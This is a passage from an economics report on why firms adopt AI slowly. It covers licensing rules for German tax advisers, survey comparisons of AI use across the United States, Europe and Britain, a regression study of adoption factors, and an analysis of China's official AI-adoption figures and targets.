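Licensing works differently because it restricts who may do a job, not which tools they may use. According to Brüll and colleagues, German law requires a licensed adviser for certain filings, including those of limited liability companies. Clients can't replace the adviser with a chatbot for these filings, but the adviser may use one. A government schedule fixes the fees for many standard services, so an adviser who halves the time spent on a return still charges the full fee and can use the time saved to serve another client. The rules also protect firms from competitors who might use AI to undercut them, and restricted entry and limits on advertising protect them further. An adviser who ignores AI is therefore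 in much less danger of losing clients than a shop that ignores it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Asking firms for their reasons doesn't settle whether slow adoption comes from inertia, caution or rules, as the Census Bureau's "not applicable" answers showed. In late 2025 the European Central Bank asked euro area firms about AI adoption and the reasons for it (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026, *Adopting and investing in AI*), but such answers have the same weakness. Lists of barriers have it too. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) collects factors from earlier research, including expected benefits, cost, bureaucracy, attitudes to risk, data quality and regulatory pathways. The list mixes sound reasons with bad ones, and "cost" could be either.

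It is more informative to change one obstacle at a time and see which firms respond.

| What changes | Inertia from mistaken beliefs | Good reason to wait | A rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm learns of profitable uses it could easily have found | Adopts and gains | Little change | Little change |
| The firm can get its money back if the system fails | Little change | Adopts | Little change |
| The rule is no longer in force | Little change | Little change | Adopts |

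The top row is the least clear-cut in practice, because new information can either correct a mistake or settle a reasonable doubt. The distinction depends on how hard the information was to get. A firm that could have learned it in an afternoon but never looked was inert, while one that would have needed an expensive trial may have been right to wait.

The startup experiment in *Mapping AI into Production* comes closest to fully testing that row. Every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to Harvard's D^3, a research institute. Those that also learned how other firms had reorganised around AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Since both groups had the tools and training, the difference must come from profitable uses that the other startups had missed. The gains were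 largest among the most successful tenth of firms, so a typical firm may have missed much less. Startups also have few old systems or settled routines, and no comparable result exists for hauliers or wholesalers.

The managers' experiment and the tax advisers' experiment both show that beliefs affect plans, but not whether the firms would have been better off with AI. None of the experiments changed the risk of buying. A researcher could do that by offering randomly chosen firms a refund if an AI system failed. If many more firms then bought one, uncertainty had been holding them back. To study the effect of rules, a researcher could compare clinics' use of a tool before and after insurers began to pay for it under a new billing code.

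Two trials are testing whether practical help leads small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to adopt AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Adoption in SMEs* describes one that offers firms access to generative AI tools or support in using them. The other, registered as *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*, evaluates training workshops in the Czech Republic. Such help makes it easier to start, so if it raised adoption, that would suggest that the need for complementary investment, as well as inertia, had been holding firms back.

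The Stanford trial recruits firms that say they want to improve their use of AI, so owners who have never thought about using it are unlikely to sign up. A trial could include such owners by choosing firms at random from a business register, offering help to half of them, and tracking sales in both halves whether or not the owners accepted.

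## How far apart are the United States and Europe, and why?

Comparing countries is another way to find out what slows the spread of AI, because they differ in their dismissal laws, their supply of trained staff and how their managers run firms. The official surveys cover different firms and ask different questions, so they don't clearly support the common assumption that Europe is well behind the United States.

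### The official European figures

In 2025, 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%, and Romania the lowest, at 5.2%.

National statistics offices have since reported large rises for 2026. Germany's rate rose from 26% to 37% (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and Finland's rose by 17 points to 55% (Tilastokeskus, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026*, 2026). On the S-curve formula, Germany's speed was about 0.5 a year, almost the same as the American speed calculated earlier. If the whole EU had moved at that speed, its rate would have reached about 29% in 2026.

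Part of the EU's rise in AI adoption from 2024 to 2025 may be due to a change in measurement. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Eurostat added generative AI to its list of seven AI technologies in 2025, so some firms that already used it may have counted as adopters for the first time.

They also measured depth as the share of firms with at least three of the listed technologies. Averaged over countries and industries, that share rose from about 3% in 2021 to about 15% in 2025. It was above 20% in IT services, publishing and telecommunications, but 5% or less in construction and in hotels and restaurants.

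Britain's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, and that 52% of larger firms did. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found slower growth in its own survey of firms with ten or more employees, where the rate almost tripled in the nearly three years to June 2026. Adoption may have sped up recently, or the telephone survey may overstate the rise.

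Information firms lead in all three countries in this table. The British finance and business services figures come from an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company that markets itself on its use of AI.

| Sector | United States | Britain, early 2026 | Finland, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms in the survey | 19.8% (May 2026) | 32% | 55% |
| Information | 39.7% (May 2026) | 61% | 96% |
| Finance | 33.9% (May 2026) | 39% | no figure |
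| Professional or business services | about 33% (late 2025) | 39% | 79% |
| Construction | among the lowest | no figure | 32% |

Finnish builders use AI more than the average American firm, although they do much the same work as American builders. The Finnish figure excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, which include most builders, so it can't be compared directly with the American one. But it suggests that AI use in construction could be much higher than the very low rates reported in the United States.

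In Britain, the share of businesses calling AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year, according to Dwelly's analysis. The 38% is close to the share in America, where about a third of businesses called AI "not applicable" in the winter of 2025–26.

### A fairer comparison

Eurostat leaves out firms with one to nine workers and asks whether a firm uses AI at all. The Census Bureau includes those firms and asks whether a firm used AI in the previous two weeks. A firm that uses AI once a month therefore counts as a user in Europe but may not in the United States.

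Willison's rates by firm size make it possible to remove the smallest American firms. If about 18% of American firms have 10 to 49 workers, and 23% of those use AI, the rate for all firms with ten or more workers in autumn 2026 was:

(18 × 23% + 2.6 × 27.9% + 1.5 × 33.5% + 0.9 × 40.7%) / 23 = about 25%

The three smaller terms cover firms with 50 to 99 workers, 100 to 249, and 250 or more. The result is only 2 points above the rate for all firms, because adoption barely varies among firms with fewer than 50 workers.

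A longer time window makes more difference. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, while 23% had workers who had used it for their tasks in the previous six months. Adding those 5 points gives a rate of about 30%, compared with an estimated 29% for the EU.

Those two figures are too uncertain to show which side is ahead. Eurostat also reads firms a list of technologies, from text mining to machine vision, which probably raises its rate, just as naming particular uses seems to have done in the American plant survey. But Eurostat's figure leaves out finance, health care and education. Finance and health care use AI more than average in the United States, so excluding them would lower the American rate slightly.

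In Finland, 83% of firms with at least 100 employees used AI in spring 2026, while Willison's rates imply about 36% for American firms of that size in the autumn. Finland is one of Europe's leaders, but its large firms probably don't use AI at more than twice the American rate. This suggests that much of the gap comes from differences in the survey questions.

### What European executives report

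A European Central Bank survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries found far higher AI use than Eurostat did. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports that about 70% of firms used AI to some degree in December 2025, but only 7% described their use as significant. The other users were experimenting with AI or using it infrequently or moderately.

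This figure is much higher than Eurostat's 20%, and most of the gap probably comes from counting experiments as use. A third survey, described in Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*, found that 42% of small, medium and mid-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management, mostly in a limited and experimental way. Firm size cannot explain the gap, because 60% of even the micro firms, the smallest group in the bank's survey, reported some use. Eurostat's figures are several months older, but growth at Germany's speed would have added less than 10 points in that time.

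Among firms with 250 or more employees, 87% used AI, but the share with significant use was about 7 to 8% in every size class. Large firms are therefore more likely to use AI somewhere, but no more likely to rely on it. However, firms decided for themselves what counted as "significant". A design studio where two of the three partners use AI all day would call that significant, while a manufacturer with 200 such users among 5,000 staff might not.

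Ferrando and colleagues also found differences by industry, age and ownership:

- Information technology and research firms had the highest share of significant users. Construction had the lowest, and transport and hotels were also low.
- Firms founded around late 2022 or afterwards, when chatbots based on large language models appeared, were much more likely to use AI intensively. They never had to convert an older way of working.
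- Companies with shares on a stock exchange or money from venture capital were among the most advanced users. Family firms and firms with a single owner were more often non-users or infrequent users.

Family firms also tend to be small and in trades such as construction and retail, so their size and trade, rather than their ownership, may be holding them back. Venture capital funds choose young technology firms in the first place.

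Firms with little or no AI use most often named a lack of AI skills as the barrier, followed by worries about data, privacy and ethics, and by incompatibility with existing systems. Micro and small firms were more likely to say that AI wasn't useful to them. In the British survey, 78% of firms planning to adopt AI and 67% of those already using it named limited skills or understanding, while 65% of non-adopters cited the lack of a clear business case. Firms seem to notice the skills they lack once they start trying to use AI, so the barriers a firm names partly reflect how far it has got with adoption.

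Light use of AI has brought modest results in both the United States and Europe. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant productivity difference between AI users and non-users overall, though users in information technology and research were more likely to report gains. In Britain, half of adopters reported modest productivity gains, and 64% saw no immediate effect on costs. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten of the American, British, German and Australian executives in their study reported no effect on productivity or jobs over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

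### Does Europe lag?

Some evidence suggests that Europe lags behind the United States. Digital investment, such as spending on software and databases, made up about 13% of total investment in the euro area in 2025, compared with 27% in the United States. The economist Alexander Bick and colleagues (2026), who surveyed workers in several countries, also found that Americans were more likely than Europeans to use AI at work.

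The investment figures reflect the supply of AI more than its use. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the European chambers of commerce, Colajanni puts the planned 2026 investment of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at about $725 billion or more. Much of this pays for data centres that serve customers worldwide. An Italian furniture maker that subscribes to an American chatbot adds nothing to Europe's digital investment, but it may use AI as much as a rival in North Carolina.

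Executives' answers suggest a smaller American lead. The study by Yotzov and colleagues found AI use of 69% across its four countries and about 78%, weighted by employment, in its American data. If the overall figure counts the four countries equally, Britain, Germany and Australia averaged about 66%. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% and a speed of 0.5 a year, that puts them a little more than a year behind the United States. The euro area's 70% is closer still to the American figure, although the bank asked a different question.

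Firm size could also make American workers more likely than Europeans to work at firms that use AI, even if firms of the same size adopted it at the same rate. Firms with 250 or more workers employ 56% of American workers but only about a third of workers in the EU's business sector. Applying Willison's adoption rates by firm size to both workforces puts 34% of American workers and 31% of European workers in firms with AI.

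The gap between European countries is much larger. Denmark led Romania by 37 percentage points in 2025. Assuming both countries adopt at the EU's speed of about 0.47 a year and share a ceiling of 100%, Romania was about five and a half years behind. The bank's survey shows a similar spread within the euro area. More than 80% of firms used AI in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria, compared with fewer than 65% in Italy and Ireland. Nearly one in five Dutch and Belgian firms reported significant use, well over twice the average.

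The evidence therefore supports a modest American lead in how many workers use AI, but not a clear lead in how many firms do. Whether a builder or wholesaler is in Denmark or Romania probably matters more than whether it is in Europe or the United States. The differences between European countries are also easier to study, because one survey covers all of them.

### Skills, dismissal rules and suppliers

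Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey used that survey to study which factors are correlated with adoption. They combined Eurostat's results for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 with data on skills, regulation and the age of the workforce, for 24 industries in 15 EU countries. Each of their 1,400 observations is one industry in one country in one year, such as Spanish food manufacturing in 2024.

They measured adoption by the share of firms with no AI, by the share with at least three AI technologies, and by an index that combines the use of each technology. They then estimated an equation of this form:

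adoption = obstacles + capabilities + incentives + workforce age + country effect + industry effect + year effect

Each item on the right has a weight that the researchers estimated from the data. The country effect accounts for everything that makes all Danish industries differ from all Greek ones, and the industry effect accounts for everything that makes IT differ from construction across Europe. The remaining variation is, for instance, how much more or less AI Danish construction uses than one would expect from Denmark's overall lead and construction's overall lag.

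The measures of skills, regulation and age predate the survey years, which reduces the risk that AI use had influenced these supposed causes. The obstacles that firms reported are the exception, because they come from the same survey as the adoption figures.

The table shows how many standard deviations the share of firms using three or more AI technologies changes when each factor rises by one standard deviation.

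| Factor | 2021 to 2025 | 2025 only |
|---|---|---|
| Computing training and specialists | +0.20 | +0.24 (weak evidence) |
| Organisational capital | +0.18 | +0.47 |
| Share of workers aged 25 to 49 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| Support for research and innovation | +0.10 (weak evidence) | no clear link |
| Internet access, speed and websites | no clear link | no clear link |
| Reported obstacles | −0.14 | −0.15 |
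| Regulation that protects suppliers from competition | −0.08 (weak evidence) | no clear link |

Organisational capital is mostly what an industry has invested in managerial skills per hour worked. Its link with adoption was strongest in 2025, when adoption grew fastest. Together with the training result, this fits the explanation that firms need complementary investment before they benefit from AI. The changes are modest. One standard deviation more training and expertise was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of firms using three or more technologies.

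Cette and colleagues measured each industry's exposure to protected suppliers in sectors that sell to everyone else, such as energy, transport, telecommunications and business services. They multiplied the industry's dependence on each of these sectors by how far regulation restricts competition there, then added the results to get the industry's burden. For example, an industry might spend 8% of the value of its output on energy and 5% on transport. In a country that scores 2 for energy regulation and 3 for transport, its burden would be 0.08 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.31. If both scores were 1, the burden would be 0.13. A higher burden may mean more expensive electricity and data connections, which raise the cost of using AI. It could also mean that suppliers have little reason to offer better services.

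The effect of national dismissal rules is hard to isolate because it can't be separated from other differences between countries. Cette and colleagues therefore tested whether strict rules are linked to lower adoption more strongly in industries where workers change jobs often. An example with invented adoption rates shows the method.

| | Lenient country | Strict country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
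| Hotels, high staff turnover | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| Power companies, low staff turnover | 20% | 17% | 3 points |

The shortfall is 4 points larger for hotels than for power companies, and the method attributes those 4 points to the rules. It leaves out the 3-point shortfall that both industries share, which could come from the rules, lower incomes, or anything else about the strict country.

By this test, strict rules on hiring and dismissal were associated with less use of AI, particularly with fewer firms using three or more AI technologies. They had no significant association with the share of firms using no AI. That makes sense if dismissal rules matter when a firm reorganises work around AI but not when someone first tries a chatbot. The rules might also help adoption in some firms, because employers who expect staff to stay have more reason to train them.

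Rules for digital markets, such as merger control and requirements to share data, were also associated with lower adoption in industries that rely heavily on digital skills. Cette and colleagues call this result only indicative because the countries' scores for these rules were so similar in 2018, the year studied. The scores also predate the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 and AI Act of 2024, so the result is not evidence about either law.

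### Which obstacles matter

Cette and colleagues grouped the obstacles firms reported into cost, personal concerns and mismatch. Personal concerns cover privacy, ethics and legal uncertainty. Mismatch covers poor data, incompatible equipment, a lack of expertise and the view that AI isn't useful to the business. On average, close to a fifth of firms reported mismatch obstacles, about 10% reported personal concerns and 4% reported cost.

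From 2021 to 2024, adoption was lower where more firms reported personal concerns or high costs, while mismatch made no significant difference. In 2025, only mismatch made a significant difference. Cette and colleagues suggest that firms first worried about the law and privacy, then found that they lacked the staff, data and systems to use AI well. They think cost may no longer have made a significant difference because AI suppliers competing for customers kept prices low.

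The mismatch group combines two explanations of lag that would ideally be separated. Some firms lack expertise and need complementary investment, while others have little to gain because AI isn't useful to them. When Cette and colleagues entered the four items separately, lack of expertise and incompatibility had the largest negative links with the use of three or more technologies, and "not useful" had practically none. None of the four was statistically significant, because industries that report one obstacle tend to report the others. The pattern favors the complementary investment explanation but doesn't confirm it.

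It is also uncertain whether the obstacles come before AI use or after it. Reported obstacles rose in every category as AI spread, and lack of expertise rose most, probably because firms discover what they lack when they try to use AI. To check for this, Cette and colleagues replaced each industry's reported obstacles with the average for the same industry in other countries, which its own AI use can hardly affect. The results held, and they also held when the researchers dropped countries and industries one at a time.

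### Age, and what the design can't show

Adoption was higher where workers aged 25 to 49 made up a larger share of staff, and lower where younger or older workers did. The effect of age was weaker in industries whose work suits AI. Cette and colleagues think workers aged 25 to 49 have useful experience and less fear that AI will take over their tasks. But an industry with many workers in their thirties may also be one that has been growing and hiring, and growing industries have more money to spend on new tools.

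A well-run industry may train its staff, invest in its managers and adopt AI for the same reason. Measuring training before AI spread rules out AI as the cause of the training, but it can't rule out that shared reason. The data also cover industries rather than firms, so even if AI use is higher in industries with more training, the firms that train may not be the ones that use AI.

The findings are also limited by the choice of 15 countries, which include Denmark but not Romania, Poland or the United States. Because the country effects absorb each country's overall lead or lag, the study can't be used to measure how much of Denmark's 42% comes from its labour laws or its skills. It explains why some industries in a country do better or worse than expected. Applying its results to the gap between Europe and the United States requires assuming that the same factors affect a whole economy and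 an industry, and in the same proportions.

### Management

Bick and colleagues instead compared whole countries, using adoption rates from Eurostat's survey and management quality scores that the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen published in 2010. They found that adoption was higher where firms were better managed.

Bloom and Van Reenen's team interviewed managers of medium-sized manufacturers about 18 practices and scored each answer from 1 to 5. On the question about production problems, a plant scored low if it fixed the fault and carried on, and high if it recorded the cause and changed its process. American firms had the highest average score, German and Swedish firms came close, and Greek firms were near the bottom.

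This is a plausible reason for both the American lead and the gap within Europe. A plant that logs the cause of every breakdown already has the records that the bottling plant's maintenance software needed, and someone with authority to act on them. It probably also notices sooner when a new tool isn't working.

A comparison of countries has few cases, however, and better-managed countries also tend to be richer, so wealth could explain the link with adoption, as it could for national exposure scores. The management scores also describe factories as they were well before 2010, while the AI that spread fastest after 2022 is used mainly in offices. National wealth can't explain the result for organisational capital, because Cette and colleagues compared industries after removing each country's overall lead. Adoption was higher where management was better in one study and where investment in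 managers was higher in the other, although the two studies have different weaknesses.

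## How far has AI spread through Chinese industry?

Chinese officials and state media gave four main figures for AI use in industry in the autumn of 2026: 10.6%, more than 30%, 34.2% and more than 80%. Each measures something different, and only some resemble figures that the US Census Bureau or Eurostat publishes. China also sets numerical targets for AI and pays for its adoption, so companies and local officials have extra reasons to report success.

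### Four official figures

Most of these figures cover manufacturers "above designated size", meaning industrial firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). English-language reports often call them "large" or "major" firms, though one with $3 million in sales may have only a few dozen workers. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) uses "major large and medium-sized enterprises" for what appears to be the same group. Roughly half a million industrial firms meet the threshold, which leaves out several million smaller manufacturers.

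| Figure | Who produces it | Which firms | What counts as use | Nearest American or European figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Manufacturers above designated size | Having adopted AI | 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees (2025) |
| 34.2% | A national industrial research centre | Manufacturers, first half of 2026 | Using AI in "key scenarios" | 22.8% of US plants, in any of six functions (2021) |
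| 10.6% | The same centre | Manufacturers above designated size, first half of 2026 | Relying on large AI models to change the business | About 7% of euro area firms, "significant" use (December 2025) |
| More than 80% | National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | "Key industries" | Not stated | None |

The ministry's 30% figure has not changed in a year. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, gave it in March 2026 for the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026) gives the same figure for the first half of 2026, and Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that a ministry official repeated it in December. At a speed of 0.5 a year, roughly the American and German pace, 30% would have become about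 41% in twelve months, and officials would presumably have said "more than 40%". Either AI is spreading through Chinese factories more slowly than that, or the ministry is repeating an old estimate.

Ma and Wang (2026) reported in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that the research centre announced the 34.2% at a manufacturing conference in September. They don't define a "key scenario", but it is presumably a particular use, such as quality inspection or production scheduling. The rate could be the share of firms that use AI in at least one key scenario, or the average share of key scenarios in which firms use it. If five of ten factories each use AI in one of four key scenarios, the share of firms is 50%, but the average share of scenarios is 12.5%.

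The 34.2% is probably a share of firms. If it were an average over scenarios, and "more than 30%" means at most 39%, the firms using AI would have to use it in at least about 88% of their key scenarios. That is hard to believe, because Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) reports that the country's showpiece factories use AI in "more than 70%" of business scenarios.

The key-scenario rate was 5.5 points higher than "last year". If "last year" means twelve months earlier, the S-curve formula gives a speed of about 0.26 a year, half the American pace. If it means the end of 2025, the speed is about 0.5 a year, the same as in America.

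"Large models" is the usual Chinese term for AI such as the language models behind chatbots. The 10.6% figure more likely counts manufacturers that have built a large model into their operations than every manufacturer whose staff consult a chatbot. Half of Danish firms were already using generative AI in a 2024 survey, so 10.6% would be surprisingly low for the broader measure.

The planning agency's figure is the least informative. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries exceeds 80%, but does not explain how the rate is calculated. China Daily (2026) lists steel, non-ferrous metals and power among the industries AI had reached by January 2026. The rate may count every industry in which some firms use AI. If so, it would be 80% even if only a few firms in each of eight out of ten key industries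 used AI.

The agency has also cited an estimate by IDC, a market research company, that industrial AI penetration rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026). If penetration follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, this would be about four times as fast as the American pace. It is more likely that IDC changed what it counted than that penetration rose this fast.

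Digitalisation figures can also be mistaken for measures of AI adoption. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) reports that 89.6% of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades by December 2025. A factory that replaces paper stock records with software counts towards that figure whether or not it uses AI.

### Less on the production line

Chinese manufacturers, like American firms, seem to use AI less in production than in other work. Production's share of AI applications rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025, but was still well below the shares of research and marketing. Zhu (2026) cites these figures in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, using data from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.

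Digitalisation is also lowest in production. Ma and Wang report that 86.3% of firms had digitalised research and design, 81.4% had digitalised management, and 69.5% had digitalised production. This fits the explanation that AI needs good records and connected systems to be worthwhile. Zhu reports that manufacturers have trouble choosing where to use AI, preparing data, building applications and measuring the results, and concludes that access to models is no longer the main problem.

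### A survey with unpublished results

China's National Bureau of Statistics asks firms questions about AI every year that would allow a much better comparison. Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026) reproduces the form. Firms report which of seven AI technologies they use, such as speech recognition, image recognition and text generation, and what they use them for, such as marketing, production, logistics and personnel. They also report whether they developed the software or bought it. European statistics offices ask similar questions, as the Czech Statistical Office's *The number of enterprises using AI technologies for a given purpose* shows.

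Factories must complete the form, and so must builders with official qualifications, property developers, and the larger shops, hotels, restaurants and service firms. Beijing extended its version to banks and insurers in 2026. The American survey is voluntary, but Chinese law requires truthful answers, and a firm that gives false ones can be fined up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases.

Beijing's rules restrict the results to the statistical system and related government departments for now. Published results would show how far Chinese construction and retail lag behind manufacturing, which the ministry's figures can't show. They would still leave out small shops and most small workshops.

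### Is China ahead?

In 2025, just over 30% of Chinese manufacturers above designated size used AI, which puts them between Europe's average firms and its large ones. Lefebvre (2026), in *Information and Communication Technologies in Businesses in 2025*, reports that 18% of French businesses used AI that year, and 58% of those with at least 250 employees. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 38 per cent used Artificial Intelligence technologies in 2025* gives 68% for Finnish firms with at least 100 employees. The Chinese category includes both workshops with a few dozen workers and giant carmakers, so its rate is what we might expect if Chinese firms used AI about as much as French firms of the same size.

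Leaving out the small firms has a large effect on the measured rate. Suppose that 30% of half a million manufacturers above the threshold use AI, and 10% of 5.5 million below it. The rate for all manufacturers would be (0.5 × 30% + 5.5 × 10%) / 6, or about 12%, the same as the American manufacturing rate in late 2025. The 10% is invented, and at 20% the overall rate would be about 21%. Whether China is ahead of America could therefore depend on its small manufacturers, which the published figures barely cover.

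Surveys that cover both countries disagree. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a think tank in Washington, lists three:

- In July 2024, 83% of organisations in China and 65% in the United States told the software company SAS and its research partner that they used generative AI, though slightly more American ones had fully implemented it.
- In March 2025, the consultancy McKinsey found almost no difference in AI use, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.
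- In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States.

Microsoft's estimate covers individuals, so it is weak evidence about factories. The Wire China (2026), a magazine on Chinese business, also reports significantly lower adoption in China than in America. The two business surveys don't clearly show higher adoption in either country, and neither sample is representative of all firms.

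### What the targets measure

China's main policy statement on AI adoption is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, released in August 2025. The programme, usually called "AI Plus", covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Its targets for the use of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The devices include phones, computers, cars and household appliances with AI built in.

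The State Council didn't say whether these percentages apply to people, firms or products, so they aren't necessarily targets for firms. Selling enough AI phones could raise the rate without any change in how factories work. In late 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council again called for AI Plus to be fully implemented, according to Economic Daily.

Eight government bodies followed with a plan for factories, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), dated December 2025 and published in January. Its 2027 targets are mostly counts: three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 industrial datasets, 500 typical uses and 1,000 exemplary companies. None of the targets is an adoption rate, but the plan told officials to set up indicators for monitoring AI use, which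 suggests that the government didn't yet have a settled way to measure it.

### Lower costs and reported success

Some of the policies make AI cheaper for a firm, and others give someone a reason to report that it is spreading.

| Measure | Lowers a firm's cost | Encourages reports of success |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers for computing power and AI models | Yes | Little |
| Pilot bases | Yes, by sharing fixed costs | Some |
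| State-owned firms as first users | Indirectly, by testing tools for others | Some |
| Beijing's payments to software suppliers | Yes | Yes, because payment requires a certificate |
| Smart-factory grades | Not by themselves | Yes |
| Percentage targets in local plans | No | Yes, for officials |

The ministry's plan encourages local governments to give firms vouchers for computing power and models. These help most with running costs, which are seldom the main obstacle in a factory. More than 30 pilot bases address the fixed cost of developing AI systems by giving firms a place to test AI and turning what works into standard solutions. Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026) reports that the planning agency wants the bases to pool computing power, models and data for problems that firms in an industry share. If an inspection system costs a million yuan to develop, it may not be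 worthwhile for one factory, but twenty factories sharing it would pay 50,000 yuan each, plus the cost of fitting it to their own lines.

State-owned firms can absorb some of the risk of trying a new tool. The plan encourages those under the central government to go first and offer large-scale uses. Private firms can then benefit from waiting to see the results before they decide whether to adopt the tool. Those results are less useful if a state-owned firm has a political reason to call its trial a success.

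Beijing's subsidies for digital upgrades lower costs but also create pressure to report success. Under the Beijing Municipal Government's *平台赋能数字化转型奖励申报说明*, a software supplier whose client passes the city's digitalisation standard can receive half the value of the contract, up to 100,000 yuan per client. The city encourages suppliers to share the money equally with clients. On a contract of 160,000 yuan, the reward is 80,000, and a client that gets half of it pays 120,000. Both sides gain if the client passes, so both have a reason to aim for the certificate even where the new system does little for production. The city's *产业链带动数字化转型奖励申报说明* offers similar rewards to large manufacturers that help their suppliers or customers reach the standard, and neither scheme requires AI.

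The smart-factory programme, which six ministries and agencies began in 2024, has four grades: basic, advanced, excellence and leading. CAICT's *智能工厂发展报告* (2026) counted more than 35,000 basic and 8,000 advanced factories in January. By the middle of the year, Xinhua reported more than 56,000 basic and 9,000 advanced ones, while the numbers in the top two grades had stayed at about 500 and 15, so nearly all the growth was at the lowest level.

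In Jiangsu, an industrial province near Shanghai, firms can assess themselves with a smart-factory scoring guide, *江苏省智能工厂梯度建设典型场景企业自评价参考* (2026). A score of 60 suggests that a firm should compare itself with the basic grade, and 90 with the leading grade, though the result is only a reference. Because the guide rates digitalisation as well as AI, the number of smart factories doesn't show how many factories use AI.

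Targets also pass from the central government to local officials. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026) adopts the 90% target for 2030 as the city's own. The research centre ranks provinces on AI use. Anhui came fifth for key scenarios and seventh for large models, and Ma and Wang report that the province had basically achieved "full coverage" of digital upgrades among larger manufacturers in key industries. An official whose province ranks near the bottom can raise its position by helping firms adopt AI or by persuading them to describe existing software as AI, and the rankings alone can't show which happened.

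### The case that China spreads AI faster

Chinese manufacturers benefit from having many similar factories close together. A supplier of AI for car parts can sell each factory a variant of the same system, learn from every installation and spread the cost of development across many customers. Seed companies began with the areas where farmers planted the most corn for a similar reason. Li Shupin, a researcher at a Chinese industrial institute, told Economic Daily that China's complete range of industries gives AI developers the largest testing ground, and that its huge market brings them results fastest.

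Xinhua reports that JAKA Robotics tested a robot that picks parts from bins at a headlight factory and adjusted it on site, cutting the time per bin from 105 to 28 seconds. The company says it also cut the time needed to set up a robot for a new use from 12 months to 57 days. These are a supplier's figures for a successful project, but faster set-up could help the technology spread because it reduces the cost for every later customer.

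China also had about 2.03 million factory robots in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS. Many of these robots repeat fixed routines and so don't count as AI, and the gap per worker is smaller because China has many more factory workers. But a factory with robots already has the controllers, engineers and digital records needed for AI.

Local governments add demand and money. Harvard D3 describes how the car-making centre of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots, to help bring the company's robots into local car supply chains. It attributes China's faster diffusion of AI partly to this kind of arrangement, in which central targets quickly become local projects.

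Fierce price competition gives manufacturers another reason to cut costs. CSIS reports that Chinese policy often supports whole industries rather than chosen firms, and that about 80% of the competition for government support is local. Many firms then enter the same industry and undercut one another. Total profits from electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024.

Low profits also make AI harder to afford. Suppose a parts maker with annual sales of 100 million yuan is considering an AI project that costs 3 million in software, training and lost output. At a 5% profit margin, the firm earns 5 million a year and can pay for the project out of one year's profit. At 1.5%, it needs two years' profit or a loan, and a price war may make lenders cautious.

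The government has begun to treat the price wars as a problem. The manufacturing plan calls for preventing "rat race" competition, and in July 2026 the industry ministry told carmakers to resist "irrational competition", the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reported. The government hasn't shown that price pressure led more firms to adopt AI than it left unable to afford it.

Cheap Chinese AI models are a weaker argument for a Chinese lead, because Chinese developers release many of them openly and foreign firms can use them too. China Innovation Watch puts the cost of running one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at about a twenty-fifth of that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The American company Airbnb uses a model from China's Alibaba for customer service, according to CSIS.

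### Ding's case against

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that people judge China's AI too much by its inventions and too little by how widely firms use them. He distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce advances new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. Diffusion matters more for a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI, because most of the economic gain comes from its use in many ordinary industries.

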